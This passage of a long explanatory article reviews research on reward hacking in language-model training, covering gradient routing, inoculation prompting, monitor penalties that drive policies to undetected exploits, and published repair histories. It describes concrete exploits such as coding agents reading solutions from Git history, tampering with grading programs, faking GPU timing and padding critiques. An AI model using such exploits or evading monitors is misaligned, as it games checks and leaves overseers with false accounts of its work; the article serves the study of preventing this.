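The first explanation fits the arithmetic game, where the undetected exploits did not emerge during training with gradient routing. It can't explain the small tasks where the policy used undetected exploits throughout. The researchers say their evidence for the other two explanations is limited. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a separate attempt to use absorption with almost no labelled examples, reports that the idea worked, but not in realistic settings.

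### How well did it work?

In the arithmetic game, the full model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers. After the researchers deleted the discard set, 1.6% of answers contained any exploit, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. In a version that allowed no hacking, the model solved 79.2% of problems, up from 60.2%.

Adding and deleting neurons was not enough to produce this result. When every rollout updated both sets, the final model solved about as many problems but hacked in roughly 22% of its answers. Anchor training mattered less here, since runs without it solved 77.8% of problems and hacked 0.4% of the time.

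On the six small tasks, gradient routing left less hacking than any other method the researchers tried, and the model still improved at the tasks. Anchor training mattered more on these tasks. Without it, performance fell almost to zero on two and below the original model's level on a third. The researchers found it hard to design suitable tasks without exploits, so they used the original tasks for anchor training and penalised flagged answers. This meant the keep set was trained against the monitor to some extent, though much less than in the runs that used penalties alone.

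#### Weaker monitors

Ward and colleagues then made the monitors less reliable by having them flag only 50%, 25% or 10% of the exploits they could recognise. Gradient routing led to less hacking than penalties at all three rates, and even at 10% it often reduced hacking considerably. However, it often left the model worse at the intended task than penalties did.

The success of gradient routing also depended on which exploits the monitor could detect. In the addition task, when the detectable and undetectable forms were swapped, the hacking rate was about 60% after the discard set was deleted. Gradient routing can remove an undetected exploit only if what the discard set learns about detected exploits carries over to it.

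On a harder version of the sorting task, the policy tried to copy the unsorted list on every prompt, even when copying earned nothing, so it never practised sorting. Gradient routing could not correct this because it left the reward unchanged. Penalties did slightly better because they made sorting more worthwhile.

#### A coding test with a larger model

In the largest experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded attempts at coding tasks. Half of the attempts contained reward hacking, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of those. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks and explicitly told it to find an exploit.

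The model trained with gradient routing hacked on none of the tasks. The original model and a model trained only on honest attempts each hacked on about 30%, and a model with the extra neurons but no routing hacked on about 80%. The model trained with gradient routing also solved tasks correctly as often as the one trained only on honest attempts.

Without the instruction to hack, the advantage was much less clear, because models trained with most of the methods hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks. Each method had only one training run. The training data were fixed, so the policy could not move to new exploits as it can during reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that gradient routing can remove a tendency to hack from a larger model, but it doesn't test whether the method prevents displacement.

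### Asking for the exploit during training

In *inoculation prompting*, developers add a training instruction that requests or permits the exploit, instead of penalizing it, and remove the instruction afterwards. The aim is to teach the policy to use the exploit when asked, so that it behaves honestly once the instruction is gone. The method doesn't use a monitor to set the reward, so training doesn't favor undetected exploits over detected ones.

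In the first experiments by Wong and colleagues, some models rarely hacked after the researchers removed the request, while others had almost fully learned to hack. The instruction that protected best against hacking also reduced performance most. In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation prompting suppressed hacking faster than penalties did but preserved honest performance less well.

The share of prompts that allow the exploit may explain part of the variation. Ward and colleagues found that when every prompt in the arithmetic game allowed hacking, inoculation prompting reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. When only half did, the method matched gradient routing on both hacking and problem-solving. A policy that hacks at every opportunity still has to learn the real task on prompts where hacking earns no reward.

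*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) says the method only partly protects against reward hacking. It also notes that Anthropic has reported using inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In a forum post, Kohonen argues that developers should not use inoculation to reduce reward hacking itself, because its main benefit is to keep undesired behaviour learned in training from spreading to other situations.

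## What do published repair histories show?

Researchers ran the earlier experiments, which used monitors and planted exploits, to study reward hacking. Most teams that train models have another aim, and they mention exploits in a paragraph or an appendix, if at all. Their notes are useful because the exploits arose in ordinary training and the developers needed to stop them. In the clearest of these histories, a new exploit followed a repair. In others, the old failure came back or the repair worked.

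### A model that learned to write critiques

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a *generative reward model*, a language model that reads two answers to a prompt, writes a critique of them and chooses the better one. Developers use such models as checkers, so the policy trained in this experiment could later serve as a checker itself.

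The simplest reward is 1 for choosing the answer people preferred and 0 otherwise. With only two options, though, a model can easily be right for bad reasons. The researchers found that 20–30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique, even from strong commercial models. They therefore added a bonus for critiques that a separate language model judged to make the same points as critiques written by people.

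The researchers first measured similarity by *recall*, the share of the person's points that also appear in the model's critique. The policy learned to write far too many criticisms. Its training reward rose, but its benchmark results got worse. The researchers then switched to F1, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of the model's points that match the person's. After longer training with F1, the responses again became far too long, this time because the policy repeated identical criticisms. The critique bonus rose while the choices became less accurate.

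The table shows how each exploit could pay. The examples are invented and assume that the person made four points.

| Model's critique | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six points, two of which match | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Twenty points, including all four | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| The original six, with each matching point written three times | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The published reward gave the bonus for an F1 above 0.5 and nothing for a lower one. A critique with twenty points has perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.33, so the switch closed the first exploit. Repeating the two good points raises F1 from 0.40 to 0.55, which earns the bonus if the comparison counts every copy as a match. Wang and colleagues don't explain why repetition raised the reward, but this account fits their next repair, which was to have the comparing model first check whether the critique repeated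 itself.

If this explanation is right, the first repair created the second exploit. Repeating a point can't raise recall, because it covers no more of the person's critique. In the worked model with two exploits, by contrast, exploit B earned the same reward before and after the patch.

The choices became less accurate even though the policy received the bonus only when it chose correctly. This can happen because a large enough rise in the average bonus makes up for some wrong choices. Suppose the bonus is worth 1, the largest value the formula allows. A policy that chooses correctly 75% of the time and gets the bonus on 30% of its correct choices averages 0.75 × 1.3 = 0.975. A policy that chooses correctly 65% of the time but gets the bonus on 90% of its correct choices averages 0.65 × 1.9 = 1.235.

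The researchers describe the order in words, without step numbers. The two measures also seem to come from separate runs, and the researchers trained with F1 for an extended period, so longer training may explain some of the change. Both exploits made the responses longer, so the policy may have been drifting towards longer responses in general. The later setup also included a second model that predicted the reward for examples without a human critique, and repetition may also have inflated its predictions. The researchers don't report whether the check for repetition worked.

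A test before training did not reveal recall's weakness. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, recall identified sound critiques at least as accurately as F1 in every comparison. Those critiques came from models that had not been trained with recall as the reward, so none of them exploited its weakness.

### Coding agents that found the answer

Coding tasks often come from real software projects, where somebody has already written the solution. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B on several kinds of work, including fixing bugs in such projects and adding features to them. Copies of the solutions were still on the machines where the tasks ran. On one bug-fixing task, a model used the version-control program Git to display the later change that fixed the bug. On feature tasks, models recovered the missing code from build folders, packaged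 releases and a package manager's caches.

In one early run, 12.33% of all rollouts on the training set of feature tasks recovered code in this way. Among those that earned reward, the share was 42.84%. These two figures imply that a rollout with recovered code was about 5.3 times as likely to earn reward as one without it:

(0.4284 / 0.5716) ÷ (0.1233 / 0.8767) ≈ 5.3

When the researchers screened these tasks with another model, it failed all eight attempts on about 83% of the usable ones. A model could therefore earn only part of the reward honestly, and it could get much of the rest by using the copied code.

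Zhang and colleagues deleted the leaked Git history and the spare copies of the code. They also protected the test files so that agents could not change the grading. They report no later exploit, but they don't give a hacking rate after the repair. Because they describe these measures as a group, we can't tell from their account whether deleting the Git history alone would have led the agents to the package caches.

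#### The same failure, three times

The same project documented its office tasks, such as handling email and calendars, much more precisely. A language model that helped grade the results was too lenient about malformed tool calls, which the system could not carry out. At step 93, one rollout earned full reward even though the system had rejected 90 calls over 144 turns. By step 95, all 256 office rollouts used for training contained rejected calls, and the reward soon collapsed.

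The researchers went back to a saved copy of the policy, changed the rules and continued training. They had to do this three times.

| Failure | Restart from | Change | Steps from restart to next failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 97 | Step 70 | Deduct 0.1 for each malformed call | 76 |
| Step 146 | Step 130 | Allow half as much text and at most 50 turns instead of 150 | 57 |
| Step 187 | Step 170 | End the rollout with zero reward at the first malformed call | None in 100 steps |

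This history has two advantages over the medical cascade. It gives the training step of every failure, and the repairs were made to a policy already in training instead of a fresh one. However, it is not a cascade, because the same failure returned each time. The malformed calls are also a doubtful example of an exploit, since the grader tolerated them but may not have given extra reward for them.

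The saved copies may have carried the problem forward, because each came from only 16 to 27 steps before a failure, when the policy may already have been making more malformed calls. The first penalty was also limited because rewards could not fall below zero. Ten malformed calls cancelled a full reward, and an eleventh did not lower it further. If every rollout for a task scored zero, training did not favor the one with the fewest errors.

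The final repair lasted for at least 100 steps. That is encouraging, but the original run had lasted almost as long before it failed.

### Cleaning the projects, then monitoring the agent

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes two rounds of repair for coding agents. In the first, the team removed later changes from each project's history, since these could reveal the solution, and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. The team then reviewed a smaller Qwen model's rollouts in the cleaned projects. Overall, 60.0% of the rollouts passed the tests.

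| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The model still searched the project's history in about a fifth of its rollouts, and those rollouts did slightly worse than average. Rollouts in which it retrieved a solution were much rarer but passed 12 percentage points more often than average. If the retrieved solutions caused that difference, training is likely to reinforce retrieval more strongly than searching the cleaned history.

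These figures don't show that one exploit replaced another. The measurements start after the team cleaned the projects, and the agents may have been looking for solutions elsewhere just as often before.

In the second round, the team added a monitor that examined each rollout's commands, network access and edits, and penalised the rollout if it found a suspicious pattern. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent inspected a sample of rollouts for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table gives the averages on three sets of coding problems. The last row is the sum of the first two.

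| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no exploit flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests, exploit flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The same monitor set the penalties and measured the results, so any exploit it missed would count as a clean pass. Ward and colleagues demonstrated this weakness when training with their penalties moved the policy to undetected exploits. Here, the fall in total passes suggests that the policy did not replace every flagged exploit with an equally successful hidden one, because the total would then probably have stayed near 69%. Some of the clean passes could still be hidden exploits.

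The monitor's list of shortcuts grows during training, so it could be a good source of evidence on cascades. To use it that way, researchers would need to know when the model first used each shortcut and when a reviewer noticed it. The Qwen Team's account of the monitor gives overall results but not these dates.

#### Changing what the checker sees

The Qwen Team also compared ways of grading web pages. One judge looked only at screenshots, and another used a mixture of evidence without operating the page. Policies trained with these judges learned to write longer and longer code to raise their scores. A third judge scored recordings of a browser carrying out planned actions on the page, such as clicking buttons and filling in forms. With this judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

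The team trained with the three judges separately, so the experiment compares checkers rather than tracing a sequence of repairs. But it suggests that developers can sometimes prevent an exploit by checking something closer to the intended goal. The team did not need a separate penalty for long code, and such a penalty might have created a new incentive.

### A repair that seems to have worked

*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) provides the best counterexample to a cascade. It tests AI assistants on tasks in a simulated smartphone. The checker compares the assistant's actions, such as sending a message or changing a calendar entry, with a list of correct actions. It requires exact matches for details such as identification numbers and uses a language model to judge free text.

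The researchers then used this checker as the reward for reinforcement learning. The policy found a weakness in search questions, where the only action that counts is the final message to the user. It learned to fill the message with increasingly complex code. In one example, the user asked which contact appeared in the most calendar events. The judge accepted a reply that introduced the answer but then gave a long, convoluted series of programming commands instead of a name.

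Froger and colleagues added the same check on the style of the message to every task. They write that this fixed the problem and prevented reward hacking in later experiments.

This may be because the check could reject many kinds of strange messages, whereas a ban on particular commands would have left similar commands available. Other parts of the checker required exact matches, which may also have left few easy alternatives. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

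The later runs have no reported hacking rates or lengths, so readers can't tell how thoroughly training tested the repair. The final checker agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 attempts, but those attempts came from various models running the benchmark. A policy trained against the checker has more opportunity to find the checker's mistakes. Even so, the case is evidence against the idea that every patch leads to another exploit.

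### Several exploits can be open at once

An exploit that developers discover after a repair may have been in use before it. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) found that agents often try more than one exploit during testing. The researchers selected 456 recorded attempts from more than 31,000 public ones on three benchmarks, and human reviewers checked each for reward hacking.

The reviewers found reward hacking in 314 attempts and divided it into 419 episodes. They counted each independent route as one episode, however many times the agent tried it. In 80 of the attempts, about a quarter, the agent tried more than one independent route.

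These attempts are not a random sample, and people deliberately elicited some of the exploits, so 314 out of 456 does not estimate how often agents normally cheat. The episodes also include failed exploits, so each of the 80 attempts did not necessarily contain two successful ones.

But the agents tried these routes within a single attempt, with no patch or further training in between. If developers had noticed and closed only the first route, they could easily have mistaken the second for a response to their repair. To tell the difference, they would need to search records from before the repair for the second exploit.

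The number of exploits can also differ from the number of faults that need repair. In 106 episodes, the agent gained access through one kind of weakness and obtained its reward through another. For example, it might take control of a file that the grader relied on, then use that file to supply a false result. Fixing either weakness could stop the exploit. A broader repair, such as grading in a separate environment, could block several exploits at once.

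A benchmark for GPU kernels gives another example of many exploits open at once. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), agents wrote programs that had to produce correct results as quickly as possible. The checks flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The four most common exploits were:

- **Lower precision.** In 259 submissions, the program used less precise arithmetic and converted the result back afterwards.
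- **False timing.** In 134, it replaced the functions that measured its running time.
- **Hidden work.** In 100, it did the work on a separate stream of GPU operations that the timer did not record.
- **Saved results.** In 67, it stored answers during the correctness check and reused them while the timer was running.

All of these exploits appeared against the same benchmark. The counts show how common each was, but they say nothing about which came first.

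### Why the published record can mislead

A list of exploits does not by itself show a cascade. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes six types of hack seen during reinforcement learning. One calls the existing operation instead of replacing it. Another does the same but adds a new kernel that only copies the result. A third runs a new kernel and ignores its output.

The paper classifies these hacks but doesn't give the order in which they appeared. The model may have started adding useless kernels because the developers banned answers without a new kernel, or all of the hacks might have been present from the start. *Kevin* does give an order, but the researchers changed the model between the two exploits.

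People can also discover exploits in a different order than a policy learns them. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that kernels trained with reinforcement learning evaded the timer by using extra streams, much like the hidden work in *SOL-ExecBench*. The suggested repair was to wait for every stream to finish before stopping the clock. The paper also describes kernels that returned before computing their results, an exploit that GitHub users detected. An exploit that outsiders find later may be no newer than one the developers found themselves.

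Developers also decide when a history ends, usually by making repairs until training works well enough and then publishing. The last repair in a report therefore tends to look successful, even if another exploit would have appeared with more training. This makes it hard to interpret the 100 stable steps after the final repair in *MACO-RL*, or the absence of further hacking in *GAIA2*.

Selective reporting could make cascades seem more common than they are, because a series of surprising failures makes a better story than a single repair that works. Suppose 100 teams each close one exploit, and another follows in 20 cases. If half of those 20 teams publish what happened but only a tenth of the other 80 do, readers will see 10 cascades and 8 successful repairs. In this invented example, cascades make up 56% of published cases but only 20% of all cases.

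The bias can also work in the other direction, because a team that searches only for the exploit it just closed may miss the next one and report a successful repair. Wang and colleagues noticed the repeated criticisms partly because the responses became extremely long and the choices became less accurate. An exploit that didn't affect length or accuracy would have been much easier to miss. Companies may also keep their failures private. Published cases can therefore show that cascades happen and that some repairs appear to last, but not how often either occurs.

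## Does repeated patching ever end?

On one view, patching eventually ends because a checker has a finite number of exploits and each patch removes at least one. *GAIA2* fits this view, since a single added check seems to have stopped the hacking there. On the other view, patching may not end, because a patch also changes which behaviour earns the most reward. Training then pushes the policy into gaps that nobody had tested or that the patch itself created.

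*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) takes the second view. It compares reward hacking to regulatory arbitrage, in which financial firms respond to a new rule by moving their business to whatever the rule doesn't cover. After a fix, models tend to game dimensions that nobody was monitoring, which the paper takes as a sign that the cause is structural.

Some arithmetic shows how both views could be partly right. Suppose a checker starts with ten exploits, and each patch closes one exploit and opens *m* new ones on average. Closing the first ten opens 10*m* more, closing those opens 10*m*², and so on. If *m* is below 1, the expected number of patches is

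10 × (1 + *m* + *m*² + …) = 10 / (1 − *m*)

| New exploits per patch (*m*) | Expected number of patches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No finite average |

The finite-stock view assumes that *m* is zero or small. Patches that close several exploits at once would shorten the sequence, and a policy that becomes more capable could lengthen it by finding exploits it couldn't reach before. Developers also don't need to remove every exploit, since those that earn less reward than honest work are unlikely to spread.

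### An experiment with 72 sets of rules

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, patched exploits automatically while training continued. They built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems in which a model earns points by proposing strategies. Thirty-two are based on real regulations with loopholes that authorities later closed. The researchers removed the later amendments and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 are invented institutions with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move the same loopholes to fictional settings, such as a magical academy.

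The policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model. Its prompt contained the rules, the scoring system and all patches so far, and asked for a high score without mentioning loopholes. Each round of training worked as follows:

1. The policy wrote six strategies in ordinary language.
2. Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model from Google, matched each strategy to a hidden list of possible actions, worked out the consequences and added up the points.
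3. The training algorithm updated the policy.
4. Gemini wrote a rule against each successful exploit, and the system added these rules to the next prompt.

The main runs lasted ten rounds, which gave 60 strategies for each rule system.

#### The reward for a new exploit

The reward for a strategy was

R = η + q if η is above zero, and R = 0 otherwise

The first term, η, was 0 if the strategy broke a patch or was malformed, 0.5 if it was valid but did not beat the best score so far, and 1 if it was valid and beat that score. The second term, q, ranked the valid strategies in the group from 0 to 1 by their points. A strategy's advantage was its reward minus the group's average reward, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

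The table gives an invented example in which the best score so far is 40. It assumes that the ranks are evenly spaced.

| Strategy | Points | η | q | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a patch | Any | 0 | None | 0 | −0.75 |
| Breaks a patch | Any | 0 | None | 0 | −0.75 |
| Valid | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Valid | 20 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.83 | +0.08 |
| Valid | 30 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.17 | +0.42 |
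| Valid, new best | 50 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | +1.25 |

In SocioHack, an exploit loses all its reward once a patch forbids it, and a strategy that sets a new record earns extra. Strategies are also ranked within a group, so the best valid one gets a high reward however few points it scores. In ordinary training against a checker, a policy that does the task properly can earn full reward and then has nothing more to gain. SocioHack's reward always leaves more to gain, so it encourages continued searching more than most rewards would.

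#### How many loopholes did the policy find?

Liu and colleagues measured *recall*, here the share of the real or planted loopholes in the answer key that at least one of the policy's strategies exploited. They compared training with two methods that used the same number of strategies without changing the model.

| Method | Training | Patches in prompt | Real regulations | Invented institutions | Fictional settings |
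|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write all strategies at once | No | No | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | No | Yes | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On the real regulations, training raised recall by 18 percentage points over repeated prompting with patches. Both methods put patches in the prompt, so this is good evidence that the updates helped the policy get around them. Four other open-weight models trained the same way reached 46% to 52%.

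The untrained model found 53.75% of the real loopholes when it wrote all its strategies at once, without seeing patches from earlier rounds. The researchers report no training run without patches, which they would need to find out whether patching led the policy to more loopholes. That comparison exists for Ji and colleagues' medical cascade, where the run without repairs showed the same behaviours in the same order.

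Recall is also weak evidence of whether one exploit follows another, because a single strategy can exploit many loopholes. On average, the first successful strategy for each real regulation covered 44.37% of the answer key, nearly three-quarters of the final figure. One plan for buying cheap airline tickets matched nine of the ten later amendments. It combined hidden-city ticketing, in which a traveller books a longer journey and leaves at the stopover, with advice to carry only hand luggage and keep frequent-flyer accounts separate from such bookings.

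### A hundred rounds of patches

The researchers then extended training from 10 to 100 rounds on five of the real regulations. They counted rounds from zero.

| Rules | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
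| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

The total number of loopholes rose throughout the 100 rounds. Liu and colleagues conclude that the contest between finding loopholes and patching them continues without settling down. This experiment supports the second view more directly than any other experiment on repeated patching.

With the airline rules, however, the policy reached its best score in the first round, and no loophole it found later scored higher. The later exploits could still receive a high training reward because the algorithm ranked them only against other strategies in the same round. Against a checker with a fixed score, an exploit worth a few points would spread only if it earned more than the policy's current average.

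In the last round, the pass rate was 17% for the airline rules and zero for the other four sets of rules. If "passing" means producing a valid strategy under the patches, the policy may have nearly run out of loopholes it could find. But this is only one round per run, and long training can also damage a policy enough that it starts failing.

The count of loopholes may also be inflated. Many of the later, low-scoring strategies kept the same underlying exploit and described it in more compliant-sounding language, so each could add to the total without adding a new way to exploit the rules. A high count can therefore mean little. In the airline run, the 65 loopholes together matched seven of the ten amendments, fewer than the single plan described earlier.

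#### Drug patents

The drug-patent rules come from the Hatch–Waxman Act, the American law that governs how generic drugs reach the market. A company with a patented drug can delay a generic competitor's approval for 30 months by suing the competitor. Companies used to get several of these delays in a row.

The policy's exploits led to patches in roughly this order:

| Order | What the patches restricted | What happened in the real world |
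|---|---|---|
| First | Repeated 30-month delays | Congress allowed only one per generic application in 2003 |
| Next | Paying a competitor to delay its generic drug | The Supreme Court exposed such deals to antitrust challenges in 2013 |
| Later | Extra protection for reformulated drugs, repeated lawsuits and moving patients to a new version | Proposed in bills that had not become law by 2026 |

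This illustrates the second view. Each restriction blocks one way of delaying competition, and the next strategy delays it in another way. The strategies all serve the same goal, much as in Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy. A limit on the total delay from all sources might have blocked several of them at once.

The match with history is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the three steps have a date, so a random order would match half the time. Liu and colleagues present this as a single case and call the match a tendency. The policy's original training data probably described all these practices, so the order may reflect how often people write about them. It may also reflect how many points each was worth.

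### Weak patches or a weakness of patching?

The SocioHack result is hard to generalise because each patch was a written rule against a strategy and left the scoring system unchanged. For example, if a social media account earned a point per thousand views, it kept earning that point no matter how many ways of inflating views the patches prohibited. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many patches restricted visible features of the score but left the mechanism of the exploit intact, and that exploitation continues unless a patch repairs the reward itself.

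They also tested how well strategies survived patches written for other strategies. They pooled the strategies found by different methods and closed the most common surviving loophole in each of five rounds. Strategies from the trained policy lasted markedly longer than those from an evolutionary search, which bred new strategies from earlier ones. When loopholes were patched individually, the two kinds needed about the same number of patches. The policy's exploits were therefore hard to close with patches aimed at other strategies, but no new strategies were added to the pool, so the test can't show whether new ones would have kept appearing.

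#### Larger penalties and more cautious training

Some scoring systems deducted points for bad outcomes, such as 100 points for a suspended account. Liu and colleagues multiplied all these deductions by values from 0 to 20. Larger deductions delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed recall.

The design of the reward may explain this. Multiplying a deduction by 20 doesn't affect a strategy that avoids the deduction, as a good loophole usually does. The training reward also depends mainly on rank, so a larger deduction matters only if it changes the order of the strategies, pushes one below the previous best, or lowers the best score that later strategies must beat.

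The researchers also tried to restrain training on three of the real regulations, which covered insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy. Without restraints, average recall was 0.70. Lowering the *temperature* from 1.0 to 0.3, which makes the model choose its most probable words more often, worked best and reduced recall to 0.57. Keeping the model close to its original version, controlling how varied its outputs were and periodically resetting its trained parameters made little difference.

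If each answer key had ten amendments, as the recorded values suggest, lowering the temperature reduced the number of amendments found from 21 to 17 out of 30. Chance may explain some of this drop, because the results rose and fell without a clear pattern as the researchers changed the settings. The researchers tested ways of slowing the search for loopholes without repairing the rules, so the failure of these restraints doesn't show that better patches would have failed.

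#### Can the judges be trusted?

Gemini simulated the outcomes, wrote the patches and decided which strategies matched the answer key, so an error by Gemini could be mistaken for a loophole in the rules. Liu and colleagues checked two of these steps with human reviewers. The reviewers' final label matched Gemini's for 93 of 100 pairs of strategies and amendments. Reviewers also checked which actions Gemini had identified in each of 64 strategies. They accepted Gemini's reading in 89.8% of individual reviews, but both reviewers accepted it for only 81.2% of the strategies.

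They also asked the policy model to predict which of two strategies would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, close to chance. The researchers take this as evidence that the policy was not simply exploiting Gemini's preferences. This is weak evidence, because training can reinforce a behaviour that earns points even if the model can't explain why. The human checks are more convincing, but they didn't test whether each patch closed the loophole it was written for.

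### Repairs that go beyond wording

Software can enforce some patches, so that they don't depend on a model following a written rule. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) present BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to attack benchmarks for AI agents. It looks for flaws, builds an exploit that scores points without solving the tasks, repairs the flaws and attacks again.

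SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real bugs, ran its tests in an environment that the agent's submission could alter, so a nine-line file could make every test report a pass. Banning that file would leave other ways to change the results. Producing the results where the submission can't alter them would block all of these methods.

On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, repeated attack and repair reduced the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100% to below 10%. On two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, BenchJack found no hackable tasks left within three rounds. This supports the finite-stock view, at least for well-designed tests. But BenchJack had also guided the repairs, and the researchers did not train a policy against the repaired benchmarks. A policy trained on them might find exploits that BenchJack missed.

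#### Measuring how much an exploit still pays

In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge a repair by whether it reduces an exploit's lead over honest work, and accept that some exploits will remain. Their system writes medical tasks and rubrics for grading the answers. Before a task is used for training, one model tries to write the least helpful answer that still meets the rubric's criteria. It also answers the task honestly, with the rubric hidden from it. If the useless answer does too well, the system adds criteria that favour the honest one and attacks the new rubric, for at most two rounds.

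The attacker counts as successful unless the honest answer outscores the exploit by at least 0.20, so an exploit can succeed while scoring lower than honest work. If the attacker still succeeds after a repair, it has found a new loophole. The system still adopts the repair if the exploit's lead is smaller than before, and after at most two rounds it uses every task for training.

Suppose an exploit earns 0.40 more reward than an honest solution before a repair, and a new exploit earns only 0.05 more afterwards. Counting exploits would show no progress, but training would reinforce the new one much less strongly.

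Adding the attacker to a system that already revised its own tasks and rubrics raised a nine-billion-parameter policy's score on a medical benchmark by 2.7 points. This suggests that imperfect repairs can be useful, but it doesn't show whether the policy found other exploits during training. The attacker was a fixed model following instructions, and a policy trained for many steps might find a better exploit.

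### A theory of repeated repair

The reward-repair method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested on simulated tasks comes with a mathematical guarantee. Instead of prohibiting one behaviour at a time, it learns a correction, *g*, and adds it to the original reward:

repaired reward = proxy reward + *g*

After each round of comparisons with the *reference policy*, which may be an older system or a simple rule-based one, the method fits *g* to all the comparisons collected so far.

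Many corrections could make the reward agree with a comparison. If a person prefers behaviour X to behaviour Y but the proxy ranks Y higher, *g* could raise X or lower Y. The method minimises

preference error + λ₁ × L⁺ + λ₂ × L⁻

The preference error is large when the repaired reward disagrees with people's choices. L⁺ penalises changes to the rewards of behaviours that the proxy already ranked correctly. When the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, L⁻ penalises changes to the preferred behaviour's reward, so the method favours lowering Y's reward instead. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as comparisons accumulate, so the method can still learn other corrections.

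A simplified task with invented rewards shows how the repair can end. The reference policy always chooses C.

| Behaviour | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 10 |
| C (reference) | 5 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 6 |

The first policy chooses A. People prefer C to A, so the method lowers the reward for A below 5. The next policy chooses D, which people prefer to C. The proxy already ranks D above C, so the method makes no correction and the policy keeps choosing D. The repairs end with a policy that is better than the reference but worse than one that chooses B. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a similar example to show that their method can stop before reaching the best policy.

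#### What the guarantee covers

Their theorem says that if the best policy for the repaired reward is the same in two successive rounds, it performs at least as well as the reference policy on the true objective. The main assumptions are:

- **Complete comparisons.** People compare every behaviour the policy can produce with every behaviour the reference can produce.
- **No mistakes.** The comparisons always favour the behaviour that falls less far short of the best possible choices.
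- **A consistent repair.** The repaired reward agrees with every comparison.
- **Full optimisation.** Training finds the best policy for the repaired reward.

If the policy hasn't changed since the previous round, people have already compared it with the reference, and the repaired reward agrees with those comparisons. The policy is the best one under the repaired reward, so none of its behaviours rank below the reference's. People's comparisons give the same order, which proves that the policy is at least as good as the reference on the true objective.

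The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy will stop changing, but the same reasoning applies to any earlier round. Once people have judged a policy worse than the reference, it can't be the best policy under a later repaired reward. Each policy worse than the reference can therefore appear only once, and if there are finitely many policies, the bad ones must eventually run out. This makes the finite-stock argument precise, and it works because the method keeps every earlier comparison and fits them all together.

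A finite number of shortcuts can still be far too many to exhaust. One of the researchers' small test problems had six states and three actions, which allows 3⁶ = 729 fixed policies. A language model that writes 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers to a single prompt, so removing bad answers one at a time would never finish in practice. The repair has to generalise, so that a comparison involving one bad answer also lowers the reward for others like it, and the theorem doesn't show that it will.

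#### Would it work for language models?

The method suits language models in one way, because developers can use the model from before reinforcement learning as the reference policy. The reference doesn't have to be good, since a randomly initialised one worked about as well as the usual one in the simulated tasks.

The assumptions are much harder to meet. Nobody can compare every pair of answers that two language models might write, and people make mistakes when judging long answers. In one simulated task, the method's performance fell when the researchers doubled the noise in the comparisons, so that a choice that had been correct 90% of the time was correct only 75%. The guarantee is also modest, since a policy can match the model it started from and still use exploits.

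Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a second result for a version of the method that sometimes explores policies it is uncertain about. After T rounds, the total shortfall from the best policy grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Four times as many rounds would then at most roughly double the total, which would halve the average shortfall per round. But the result only holds if the true reward is a weighted sum of features that the developers already know. For a medical answer, the developers would need a complete list of what matters to the patient, which a proxy reward lacks. The main experiments used the simpler version without this exploration.

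A repaired reward can fail under longer training even when no language model is involved. In three of their tasks, the researchers trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repairs. Performance held up in traffic control and improved in pandemic planning, but it eventually got worse in a task that involved giving insulin to simulated patients. The repairs had seemed sufficient there only because training had stopped early enough. The researchers advise using the same amount of training after the repairs as during them, so a developer who trains for longer may need to start repairing again.

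## Do later exploits become more serious?

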